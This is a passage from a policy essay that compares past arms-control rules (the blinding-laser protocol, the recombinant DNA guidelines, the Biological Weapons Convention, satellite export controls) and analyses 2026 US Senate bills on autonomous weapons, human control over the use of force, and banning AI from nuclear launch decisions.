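The same conference offers a better test. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that delegates completed only one of their two main tasks, the laser protocol. They did not finish strengthening the rules on landmines, which armies had used for decades. This only partly supports the sceptics, because mines were both more useful than blinding lasers and already in the arsenals. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the laser protocol succeeded because the weapons had little military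 value or because the rules came early. In 1997 many states banned anti-personnel mines completely, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

Military value also cannot explain why states chose to ban blinding lasers in particular. A critic in Just Security finds it illogical to forbid lasers that blind while allowing lasers that kill. The Red Cross answered that blindness leaves people severely disabled and almost totally dependent on others. Many people evidently found deliberate blinding repugnant in a way that ordinary wounding was not. That revulsion gave governments a reason to ban the weapon, and its modest military value probably made the ban easy to accept.

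### Recombinant DNA

Scientists themselves made one of the best-known early rules in biology. By 1974 researchers could combine genetic material from different sources to make recombinant DNA, but they knew little about its dangers. That April the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group of colleagues at MIT, and in July they published an open letter asking for a temporary halt to certain experiments. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to create an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

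Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, researchers everywhere observed the pause. It probably helped that the request came from leaders of the field, left most research alone, and was due to end after a meeting already being planned. Researchers also had little to gain from breaking the pause, since publishing the experiment would reveal that they had done so. The pause did not stop commercial preparations, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974.

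About 150 scientists and a few lawyers met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The scientists agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, from ordinary good practice to sealed facilities. The NIH committee held its first meeting immediately afterwards, and in 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the same approach. The guidelines applied to laboratories that received NIH funding, so researchers who broke them could lose their grants.

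The pause had lasted about seven months. The NIH then revised the guidelines repeatedly, mostly loosening them as experience suggested the early fears had been too great. US policy on the riskiest laboratory research has since developed separately. It is hard to say how much harm the original rules prevented, and they may have prevented none. But they put little burden on research, let it continue, and made someone responsible for correcting them. Compliance was also far easier to get than it would have been from people trying to build a weapon, because the researchers wanted to avoid an accident.

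### The Biological Weapons Convention

While Berg and his colleagues were asking for caution, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret programme to use the new genetics for weapons. It had already signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, with the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain as its official custodians.

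The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention came after biological weapons but before genetic engineering. President Nixon had given up the American biological arsenal in 1969, partly because his advisers thought it added little to nuclear weapons. Under Article I, states may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, or weapons designed to deliver them. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers organisms that nobody could make or had imagined in 1972.

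However, the same dependence on purpose makes violations hard to prove. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and its equipment can look much like a weapons plant's. The treaty created no inspection body. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet officials hid much of the programme inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but outside scientists could not examine the site, and some found the meat explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In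 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak, and an international team showed that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the site.

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's custodians, had violated it on a huge scale for about 17 years. The treaty still gave other governments a clear legal reason not to start programmes, and it gave defectors and investigators a standard to measure Soviet conduct against. But the best-documented disarmament, Nixon's, came before the treaty and was done for reasons of American policy.

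States later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. Inspecting biology is harder than counting missiles, and even states that comply with the treaty may have trade secrets to protect.

### Commercial satellites

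People can also obey a rule faithfully and regret it. In 1998 American politicians learned that two US companies, Loral and Hughes, might have helped China without permission while analysing failed launches of satellites on Chinese rockets. They worried that this help would also improve Chinese missiles. The Congressional Research Service (2000) notes that at least three classified studies reportedly found harm to national security. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* describes how President Clinton's opponents also used the issue to call him soft on China.

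Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1999, which Clinton signed in October 1998. Section 1513 of the act, *Public Law 105-261*, moved "all satellites and related items" from the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods to the State Department's munitions list. From March 1999, a commercial television satellite needed the same kind of export licence as a weapon. The law made no exception for simple technology or for parts that a customer could easily buy from another country.

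This rule was early only in that Congress wanted to prevent future improvements in Chinese missiles. Companies had already been selling satellites abroad for years, and the State Department had traditionally controlled their export.

Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the measure, now says in Townhall that it encouraged foreign companies to market "ITAR-free" satellites, which had no American parts covered by US arms-export rules. He is arguing against new controls on AI chips, so he has reason to emphasize the failure. But Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, did sell China a satellite that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched it in 2007. It is less certain how much business American firms lost because of the measure, since European manufacturers were strong competitors anyway.

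The reversal was slow because only Congress could change the statute. In April 2012, the Defense and State Departments published their conclusion that most commercial communications satellites could safely return to the Commerce Department's list. In December, SpaceNews reported that Congress had voted to give that decision back to the president, just over 14 years after Clinton signed the original act. Officials did not put new rules into effect until 2014.

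Congress kept the restriction on exports to China. *Satellite Controls* (Liang, 2012) reports that the president could move satellites off the munitions list only if they were not going, directly or indirectly, to China, North Korea or certain other countries. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule in 1998, which would have addressed their worry without treating a sale to Canada as a sale of arms.

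Tiahrt's comparison with chips is weaker. Foreign companies already made good satellites in 1998, but a few firms in the United States and allied countries still dominate the most advanced chips and the machines for making them. Tiahrt cites Huawei's rising chip shipments as evidence that this lead is shrinking. Whether or not it is, the satellite case supports his complaint about putting technical lists in a statute more than it supports having no controls.

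### Four conditions for success

The table shows whether each rule was narrow, whether the parties gave up something of little military value, whether others could check compliance, and whether the rule was easy to revise.

| Rule | Narrow definition | Low military value | Compliance checks | Way to revise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons, 1899 | Partly; also covered "similar" new methods | Yes, at first | Bombing was visible | Expired after five years | Kept while bombing was impractical; major powers then left |
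| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Probably, though disputed | No inspections; injuries might reveal use | Review conferences | No open adoption by armies |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Yes | Not a weapons rule | Publication and grant conditions | NIH could amend it | Kept, then relaxed |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | No, defined by purpose | Washington thought so; Moscow did not | No inspections | Review conferences, by consensus | Massive secret violation |
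| Satellites, 1998 | No | The main sacrifice was commercial | Export licences | Act of Congress | Kept, but helped foreign rivals |

Five cases are too few to test four conditions, since even a simple yes or no for each condition gives 16 possible combinations. The cases are also famous ones, so the table leaves out rules that worked quietly and proposals that negotiators abandoned. Knowing how a ban turned out may make it too easy to decide that the weapon had little value. And nobody can observe what would have happened without the rules. Armies might have lost interest in blinding lasers anyway, and recombinant DNA might have caused no accidents.

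The comparison still helps show where a new rule is likely to have problems. Neither the laser protocol nor the Biological Weapons Convention had inspectors. The protocol has held so far, but the Soviet Union violated the convention almost from the start. The most likely explanation is that Soviet leaders badly wanted biological weapons, while few governments cared as much about blinding lasers. Inspections seem to matter most when a government has a strong motive to cheat. This suggests that a ban on AI targeting software would be very hard to sustain, because armies already value the software and outsiders cannot easily see how they use it.

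The case for narrow definitions is more mixed. A narrow definition made the laser protocol acceptable, and the satellite rule was expensive because it covered a whole class of goods, whatever the buyer wanted them for. But the Biological Weapons Convention's broad definition still works well, since it would cover a pathogen designed with an AI model as surely as one grown in 1972. The convention is broad about methods but, unlike the satellite rule, specific about purpose.

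Revision can weaken a rule as well as improve it. The balloon declaration's expiry date helped win unanimous agreement in 1899, but it let the major powers leave just as bombing became practical. The NIH could adjust its guidelines as evidence came in because it alone was responsible for them. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention hold a review conference about every five years, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can block a change that all the others want.

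## Human judgment over the use of force

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. American forces already had some weapons that could pick their own targets, mainly guns and missiles that protect ships and bases from incoming fire, but they had not widely fielded autonomous weapons for attack. The directive therefore came after the capability existed but before the armed forces depended on it. Like the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA, the directive is easy to revise, and the department updated it in January 2023. But unlike the NIH, which was regulating other people's laboratories, the Defense Department is restraining itself, so its leaders can also loosen the rule when it gets in their way.

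### How Directive 3000.09 works

Under the directive, a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself counts as autonomous even if a person is watching and could stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. A missile that steers itself towards a tank its operator has chosen is semi-autonomous, whereas one that searches an area for any tank is autonomous.

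Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons meant for attack must also pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering review the design. They check that it allows for human judgment, that the weapon will stay within limits of time and place or stop if it cannot, and that plans exist for testing and legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering, and the three officials check that tests have shown that the weapon works in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool it, and that operators understand its controls. Significant changes require new tests.

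The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior reviews. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the weapons do not target people. The 2023 version extended this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment are also exempt. These categories cover most of the autonomous weapons in service in 2012, so the closest scrutiny applied to weapons that hardly existed yet.

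The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Almost any useful weapon is urgent in wartime, so the waiver could apply just when commanders most want to skip the reviews. Congress now requires reports on approvals, but the department does not routinely publish the outcomes of reviews, and outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

The directive may soon change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the department to rewrite it. The 2023 version was still the latest when the article appeared that summer.

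### What counts as human control

The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" covers the whole decision to use a weapon. A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where to launch, for how long and against what kinds of target, without anyone having to approve each strike. Because what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, one rule can cover both a torpedo and a swarm of drones, but Liang notes that the phrase has never been clearly defined. When Senator Elissa Slotkin used similar words in a bill, a critic in Responsible Statecraft called the undefined "appropriate" a loophole that would probably make the bill meaningless.

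A stricter rule would require a human to approve each attack. An inspector could check the records for that approval. But the rule would forbid defences that have to fire faster than a person can react, and it would not ensure that the person had thought about the decision. In a coalition letter publicised by Americans for Responsible Innovation, signatories including a former Pentagon director of AI policy ask that humans keep final authority over lethal force. That sounds like approval of each attack, but an officer who launches a drone to hunt for tanks might also claim to have made the final decision.

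"Meaningful human control" is meant to rule out nominal human involvement. The British campaign group Article 36 proposed the phrase in 2013, and it has since become common in treaty talks. It usually means that a person must know enough about the target and its surroundings, have time to think, and be able to stop the attack. States have not agreed on a definition. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), none of the military AI bills that senators introduced in May and June 2026 has a comprehensive one.

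The same article finds that "ultimate human responsibility", Senator Mark Kelly's standard, comes closest. Under this standard, commanders and operators must be able to understand the weapon's situation, supervise the weapon, stop it and keep its use lawful. The standard doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and such approval isn't enough if the person understands too little.

### How far the capability has arrived

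Most of the military AI use documented in 2026 involves software that helps people choose targets, rather than weapons that select targets on their own. In a June court filing, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer said that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, was used during the war with Iran. According to Just Security, he declared that it had contributed to work in the Maven targeting system that sent more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes, but many teams were working at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target.

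The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets struck by American and Israeli forces over 40 days of that war, a pace it called nearly unprecedented in modern conflict. Just Security cautions that nobody can say for certain that AI made this pace possible, though American commanders say the tools let them act faster. Such software is not new. US forces used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi.

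There is less public evidence on autonomous attacks. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the United States and other countries are increasingly deploying autonomous weapons, and that the use of AI has grown rapidly in the wars in Iran and Ukraine. But a military can use AI in a war without letting a weapon pick its targets. Some drones in Ukraine carry software that keeps them flying at a target after jamming cuts the radio link. If a pilot chose the target, the drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition. Letting the drone pick its own target may require only a software change, which observers on the ground would struggle to detect.

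Armed forces have strong reasons to let weapons act without human control, and the most obvious is speed. A sea-skimming missile travelling at 300 metres a second, first seen 30 kilometres away, reaches a ship in 100 seconds. If ten arrive together, the crew has an average of ten seconds for each. Another reason is jamming, because an enemy who can cut the link can defeat every drone that needs a pilot. An army that needs one operator per drone is also limited to flying as many drones as it has operators.

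Supporters also argue that machines might kill fewer civilians than frightened or exhausted people do. This could be true for some tasks, but it needs evidence from the conditions in which the weapon will be used. In early tests, Maven correctly identified only 60 percent of tanks, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Just Security. Slotkin's bill accommodates the supporters' argument by allowing a waiver of its limits on autonomous weapons, but only if, among other things, the system's error rate is no higher than a trained operator's.

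The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed adding more than $1 billion for uncrewed vessels in fiscal year 2027, so the armed forces will probably depend more on autonomous systems.

### Senator Kelly's bill

Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, S. 4682, on 4 June. Its definition of an autonomous weapon closely follows the directive's. The bill defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency" in the ways described above. It defines the use of force as physical force, lethal or not, which leaves out cyberattacks.

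The main duty covers autonomous weapons and also any "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, buys or operates, so it would reach targeting software such as Maven. The secretary of defense must ensure that each system, "to the maximum extent practicable", meets six design requirements:

1. Operators can supervise the weapon during a mission.
2. Commanders or operators can intervene or stop the use of force.
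3. Fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control when an enemy jams, deceives or attacks the system, or when it degrades.
4. Operators get enough information about the system's status and "decision logic" to understand and control it.
5. The system keeps records of target data, its logic and the operators' actions, so that investigators can review an attack afterwards.
6. The system operates in line with American and international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

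The first three apply only "when appropriate given system design".

The phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" is common in American statutes and still requires the department to do what it feasibly can. It fits badly with the sixth requirement, because it implies that a weapon need obey the law only as far as practicable. But the bill does not suspend any other law, so this is probably just careless drafting. The larger problem is that the department would mostly decide for itself what is practicable, since outsiders would rarely see a classified design and would probably struggle to get a court to hear a complaint about it.

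"When appropriate given system design" is weaker because it lets developers use a design's shortcomings as an excuse. If engineers build a drone without a radio link, they can say that supervision in flight is inappropriate because the drone has no link. The phrase has a reasonable purpose, since nobody can call back many torpedoes and homing missiles, and an absolute rule could outlaw weapons that forces have used for decades. But lawmakers could protect those weapons by listing them, or by requiring an independent official to decide when supervision is impossible and give Congress the reasons. As drafted, the phrase also appears in the definition of ultimate human responsibility, so it weakens the bill's central standard as well as three of the design requirements.

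The bill's strongest protection is certification. The department could not field a weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision unless the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation certified that the weapon allows for ultimate human responsibility and that tests have shown it to be secure, safe and reliable. The director's office oversees realistic testing of new weapons, separately from the programmes that build them. An independent team would also try to defeat the weapon with jamming, false signals and other forms of manipulation.

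Certification is firmer than the directive's reviews because a testing official makes the decision and the bill contains no waiver for urgent need. But the requirement appears not to cover weapons that work only under human supervision. The bill also requires retesting after any significant software update or change in operating environment. This is sensible because an update can change an AI's behaviour in unexpected ways, but an army at war may want to update its drones every week. Without fast testing, commanders would have to choose between using old software and breaking the rule.

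A central repository would collect reports of malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and near misses. Units would have to report cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. This is one of the bill's best ideas, because a wrong target that an operator rejects reveals the same problem as one that is attacked, without anyone being killed. The model is aviation safety reporting, which depends on people admitting mistakes, so the bill would require the secretary to let operators raise concerns about reliability without fear of reprisal. Congress would get a classified briefing on the findings at least twice a year, but the public might learn little.

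The bill would also require regular tests of operators' ability to identify targets manually, so that they can still work when the software fails, and would establish an office for reducing civilian harm. Under the last section, nothing in the bill prohibits autonomous weapons "designed to intercept incoming threats" as long as human supervision remains part of the operational design. This reassures the Navy without exempting its defences from the bill's other requirements. But the bill does not define "incoming threats", so the term could cover a crewed aircraft mistaken for a hostile one as well as a missile.

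### Two stricter bills

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697, the HALO Act) would write into law two senior reviews that closely follow the directive's. It adds a requirement that the department identify, for each engagement or class of engagements, a "designated commander" who is accountable however much the AI contributed. A professor quoted by Small Wars Journal says Congress is worried that an autonomous system might kill civilians with no clear human decision-maker, and this requirement addresses that worry. But the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. Read literally, that could be a general far from the fighting who knows nothing about the attack.

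The HALO Act limits what a weapon may do alone more firmly than Kelly's bill does. The weapon must operate within a set time, area and group of targets, and a commander must review any material expansion of these limits. If an uncrewed weapon loses communications, it may engage only targets that an authorised operator has already selected. A missile-defence system that is otherwise exempt from the senior reviews would need them if its engagement zone included a densely populated area. Testing would have to include a realistic civilian presence.

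Some of the bill's drafting needs repair. One exception seems meant for defences against incoming missiles and drones when there is no time for a person to approve each shot and nobody is likely to be killed or seriously hurt. As written, it covers systems for "defense against incoming munitions, rockets, artillery, mortars, missiles" or "unmanned aircraft systems". The second phrase could exempt drones themselves instead of defences against them. The bill also orders the secretary to stop using any current system that fails its review, but then calls for a plan that may include a justification for continuing to use it.

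Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, S. 4656, takes the opposite default. It would forbid the department to develop, buy, field or use autonomous weapons unless an exception applies. The exceptions include supervised defence of bases and crewed platforms against attacks by objects such as missiles and aircraft, the interception of surface-to-air missiles, and non-lethal action against equipment. Even when an exception applies, the secretary would have to certify that the weapon has passed legal review and realistic tests, and tell Congress at least 30 days before fielding it.

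For any other autonomous weapon, the department would have to ask Congress for permission and explain in a classified annex why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job. It could field the weapon only after Congress passed a joint resolution naming the system and its mission. Special procedures would prevent a Senate committee from blocking the request and would limit floor debate to ten hours, but the resolution would still need a majority vote. Permission would expire after three years. Requiring approval would make Congress share responsibility for each new kind of weapon. However, legislators would have to judge technical details that few of them understand, and a rival could field an equivalent weapon while they deliberated.

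Gillibrand's bill also treats AI that supports lethal targeting as a "high-consequence" use. An under secretary or an equally senior official would have to approve the use in writing, and an identified person or chain of command would need the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override the AI. The word "practical" is important because an operator may have a stop button but no time to decide whether to press it.

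### The committee's text

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang reports that the text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and takes substantial parts from Kelly's. It combines the two American standards by requiring that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and that weapons let commanders and operators exercise ultimate human responsibility. It also includes design requirements much like Kelly's six, the existing reviews, testing duties and an incident repository.

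It also adds a way to define "appropriate." According to Just Security, officials would sort autonomous weapons and targeting AI into two risk tiers, each with its own required level of human judgment. The department would still choose the tier for each system, but it would have to commit to an answer before it urgently needed a particular weapon. A separate section requires regulations that keep the use of force under a clear, accountable human chain of command.

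The committee would forbid lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the text quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The same part of the bill bans AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons and restricts its use for domestic surveillance. Just Security considers these limits stronger than Slotkin's because the committee left out her waiver. Omitting the waiver does make the procedure stricter, but the bill leaves "appropriate" undefined, so an official who wants to use a weapon doesn't need a waiver if he can call the existing level of human judgment appropriate.

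Putting the reviews into law would still matter, because the president could no longer remove them by having the directive rewritten. He ordered a rewrite five days before the committee finished its draft. The House committee's version would instead have the department update the directive and decide more of the detail. That bill had stalled by mid-July after a failed procedural vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House approach would be easier to correct if the technology changes, and difficulty of correction was the main failing of the 1998 satellite law. But the reviews would then depend on the people whose decisions they are meant to check.

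The Senate Armed Services Committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, according to Liang, and it supports a new command for robotic systems. A four-star official would lead the command, whose work would include training and doctrine. Liang describes the command as a requirement, but the committee's own summary describes the bill as "permitting" the department to set it up, as does Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. One committee staffer told reporters that war is changing so quickly that drone work needs some central direction, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*.

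The command would also get some powers over testing and limited powers to buy equipment. This could speed up fixes, because the people who train with drones would also help to test them. It could also put pressure on testers to approve drones, since the command's success would depend on getting them into service. That makes an independent tester especially important, but Liang reports that the administration has proposed cutting the budget of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds.

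The cut shrinks the office while the new duties give it more work. Rules that depend on tests need engineers, test ranges and people who can imitate an enemy. If the office lacks them, either weapons will wait for approval or officials will approve them on thin evidence, and in wartime the second seems more likely. Congress could prevent this by setting a minimum budget and staff for the office alongside its new duties.

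### Three test cases

The table applies the competing standards to three situations. One involves a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its operator chose only a type of target, such as enemy radars, before the enemy jammed the link.

| Standard | Ship's automatic missile defence | Loitering munition after jamming | Operator approving a target every few seconds |
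|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Allowed, without senior review | Can be allowed after review | Probably allowed |
| Human approval of each attack | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Meaningful human control | Probably met if the crew sets limits and supervises | Doubtful | Probably not met |
| Kelly's bill | Allowed with supervision | Depends on the qualifiers | Unclear; no minimum time |
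| HALO Act | Mostly exempt if harm to people is unlikely | Probably forbidden, but ambiguous | Tests of decision time are optional |
| Gillibrand's bill | Allowed after certification | Forbidden unless Congress approves | Needs senior approval and a practical ability to override |

Automation is easiest to justify in missile defence, because the targets are usually objects and a missile that gets through may sink a ship. The crew exercises judgment mainly when it turns on automatic mode, sets the area to defend and watches for friendly aircraft. But in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three crew members. A rule that exempts missile defence from the strictest reviews should still require testing near friendly and civilian traffic.

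The jammed drone is a harder case. If the operator had chosen a particular radar before losing contact, all the standards could allow the attack, except one that required continuous control. The dispute arises when the drone chooses among several radars or finds one that appeared after the link failed. Under Kelly's bill, the manufacturer could program the drone to abort when it loses contact, or argue that manual control is inappropriate for a weapon built to work under jamming. The HALO Act's wording seems to forbid the attack, but might permit it if "previously selected" includes choosing a type of target in advance.

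If the drone aborted whenever its link failed, the enemy could easily defend against it by jamming the link. But jamming also prevents the operator from calling off the strike if an ambulance has parked beside the radar. A more practical rule might let the drone continue based on what a commander knew at launch, but only against military equipment, within a small area and for a few minutes. The acceptable limits would be wider over open sea than over a town.

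An operator who approves targets on a screen may exercise very little control over the use of force, even though this role seems to best satisfy the demand for human control. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and a human must approve every attack. Careful reviewers who catch 80 percent of the mistakes would let 10 wrong targets through, while hurried reviewers who catch 20 percent would let 40 through.

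Kelly's bill would require better information and training for such an operator, but it sets no minimum time for a decision. Under the HALO Act, testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. The act also might not cover a general platform like Maven, because it excludes systems that are not weapons and systems that only identify possible targets. Gillibrand's bill covers targeting software more clearly.

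### What civilian-protection experts want

Critics concerned with civilian protection see the human operator as the central problem. An article in Just Security warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. It cites reporting that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, often treated its recommendations as though a human had made them. People may also lose the skill to notice errors if software does most of the work. The Senate committee partly accepted this concern. Its bill would require the department to study how AI affects the skills troops need in combat.

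The article also criticises the bills for concentrating on the last decision before an attack. By then software may have filtered the images, traced somebody's movements and recommended a strike, and an operator who sees only the result cannot check those earlier steps. None of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of the risk to civilians before the department deploys an AI system, or an investigation of AI's role after a strike harms civilians. The incident repositories would mostly record technical failures, so they could miss cases where a system worked as designed but still helped people attack the wrong building.

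The strike on an elementary school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran campaign, shows why this matters and how hard it is to assign blame. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. The latest reporting cited by Just Security suggests that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. The department had not publicly completed its investigation by July. If those reports are right, a rule that merely kept a human in charge would not have protected the school, but a duty to resolve such warnings before a strike might have.

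Not all of the critics want less AI. Contributors to Just Security have also complained that the department neglects AI tools that could better protect civilians while it pays for lethal ones. Better software might, for instance, flag a school that has opened since the last satellite image. A computer can also check a list of protected sites much faster than a person can, which suggests that speed and restraint don't always conflict.

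Testers could measure how much time a person needs to judge a target. Software cannot determine this, and the 2026 bills do not specify it. Testers could insert known errors among the targets on an operator's screen, run the exercise at the speed commanders expect in war, and count how many errors the operator catches. If the operator catches far fewer as the pace rises, the department could limit the pace, add reviewers or restrict the software to simpler targets. Congress could require such a test by changing "may" to "shall" in the HALO Act and applying the provision to targeting software as well as weapons.

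## Outright prohibitions: nuclear launch and fully autonomous weapons

Most of the 2026 Senate bills control autonomous weapons through procedures such as reviews and tests. A flat ban needs no reviewers, so cutting their budget cannot weaken it, and an officer can recognise an unlawful order without knowing the result of an earlier review. But a ban also forbids any good use that lawmakers failed to foresee, and they have to change the law to correct the mistake.

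A ban makes most sense when lawmakers can define the forbidden act precisely, when nobody has a good case for an exception, and when going without the capability would do little harm, even if the legislature takes years to reconsider. A ban on letting computers decide to launch nuclear weapons comes close to meeting all three conditions, but a ban on all autonomous weapons does not, because navies already rely on some of them to stop missiles.

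### The decision to launch

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have denied federal money for using an autonomous weapon to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select targets for one, without "meaningful human control". Congress did not pass it.

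Congress put a weaker statement into the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. The act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The statement shows the Defense Department what Congress wants, but it carries no penalty and doesn't clearly forbid any particular system.

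A month earlier, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China had met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's commitment was new. The two presidents did not define human control or agree on how to verify it, and they did not mention the software that detects an attack or plans a response.

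The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 text goes further than any of these statements. Liang reports that it would categorically prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The prohibited decision is easy to identify, since in the United States only the president can order a launch. The ban would also require little change now, because people already carry out each step between the president's order and the missile.

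Some people would allow exceptions to a ban on automated nuclear launch. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, argued in *War on the Rocks* that new missiles were leaving the president too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an automated system to guarantee retaliation. The Soviet Union built something partly like this in the 1980s. By most accounts its Perimeter system would have passed launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership had gone silent.

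The United States has missile submarines that an attacker would struggle to find, so it could still retaliate hours or days after losing its capital. This is partly why it gives up little by banning automated nuclear launch. Other nuclear powers may give up more with such a ban, and a country with only a few land-based missiles might be more tempted to automate.

Even governments that accept the principle disagree about how far it extends. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. According to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. Russia voted against, as did the United States, Britain and France, despite the three countries' 2022 promise. The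 resolution covered whole command systems, including a great deal of routine communications equipment, which may explain part of the resistance.

A year later, 75 states at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control of nuclear arsenals, as reported in ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

### When the machine only advises

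Suppose an AI system reports that missiles are coming. Another program ranks the responses, and the president, with a few minutes to decide, picks the top one. This probably does not violate the Senate committee's ban, because a human made the decision. The committee probably did not mean "use for a decision" to include software that informs the decision, since that might forbid AI anywhere in the warning system, and the committee would probably have said so if it meant that.

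False warnings have happened without AI. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. A better system would produce fewer false alarms, but it might also make officers less willing to doubt its warnings.

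The rarity of nuclear attacks makes this worse, as some invented numbers show. Say that on a given day in a crisis the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000, that the AI detects 99 percent of real attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. When it raises an alarm, the probability that the attack is real is about

(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001) = 0.09.

So if a system gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, 91 percent of its alarms would still be false. To guard against this, the United States has long looked for confirmation from a different kind of sensor, such as ground radar after an infrared satellite. If the radar also detects 99 percent of attacks, and wrongly confirms only 1 percent of the satellite's false alarms, the probability that a confirmed alarm is a real attack rises to 91 percent.

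That improvement depends on the sensors making mistakes independently. If one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, the same flaw could produce both warnings. In the worst case, the second warning adds no information and the probability stays at 9 percent. Congress could address this with a narrow ban, requiring at least one source of warning to reach commanders without passing through an AI model. Engineers could check compliance from a diagram of the system. The ban might make that source less accurate, but the others could still use AI.

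A program can also influence the president by ranking nuclear options, even if military planners prepared all of them in advance. It might rank waiting last because its designers measured success by the number of enemy missiles destroyed. The president would see a recommendation but have no time to ask how the program had weighed one city against another.

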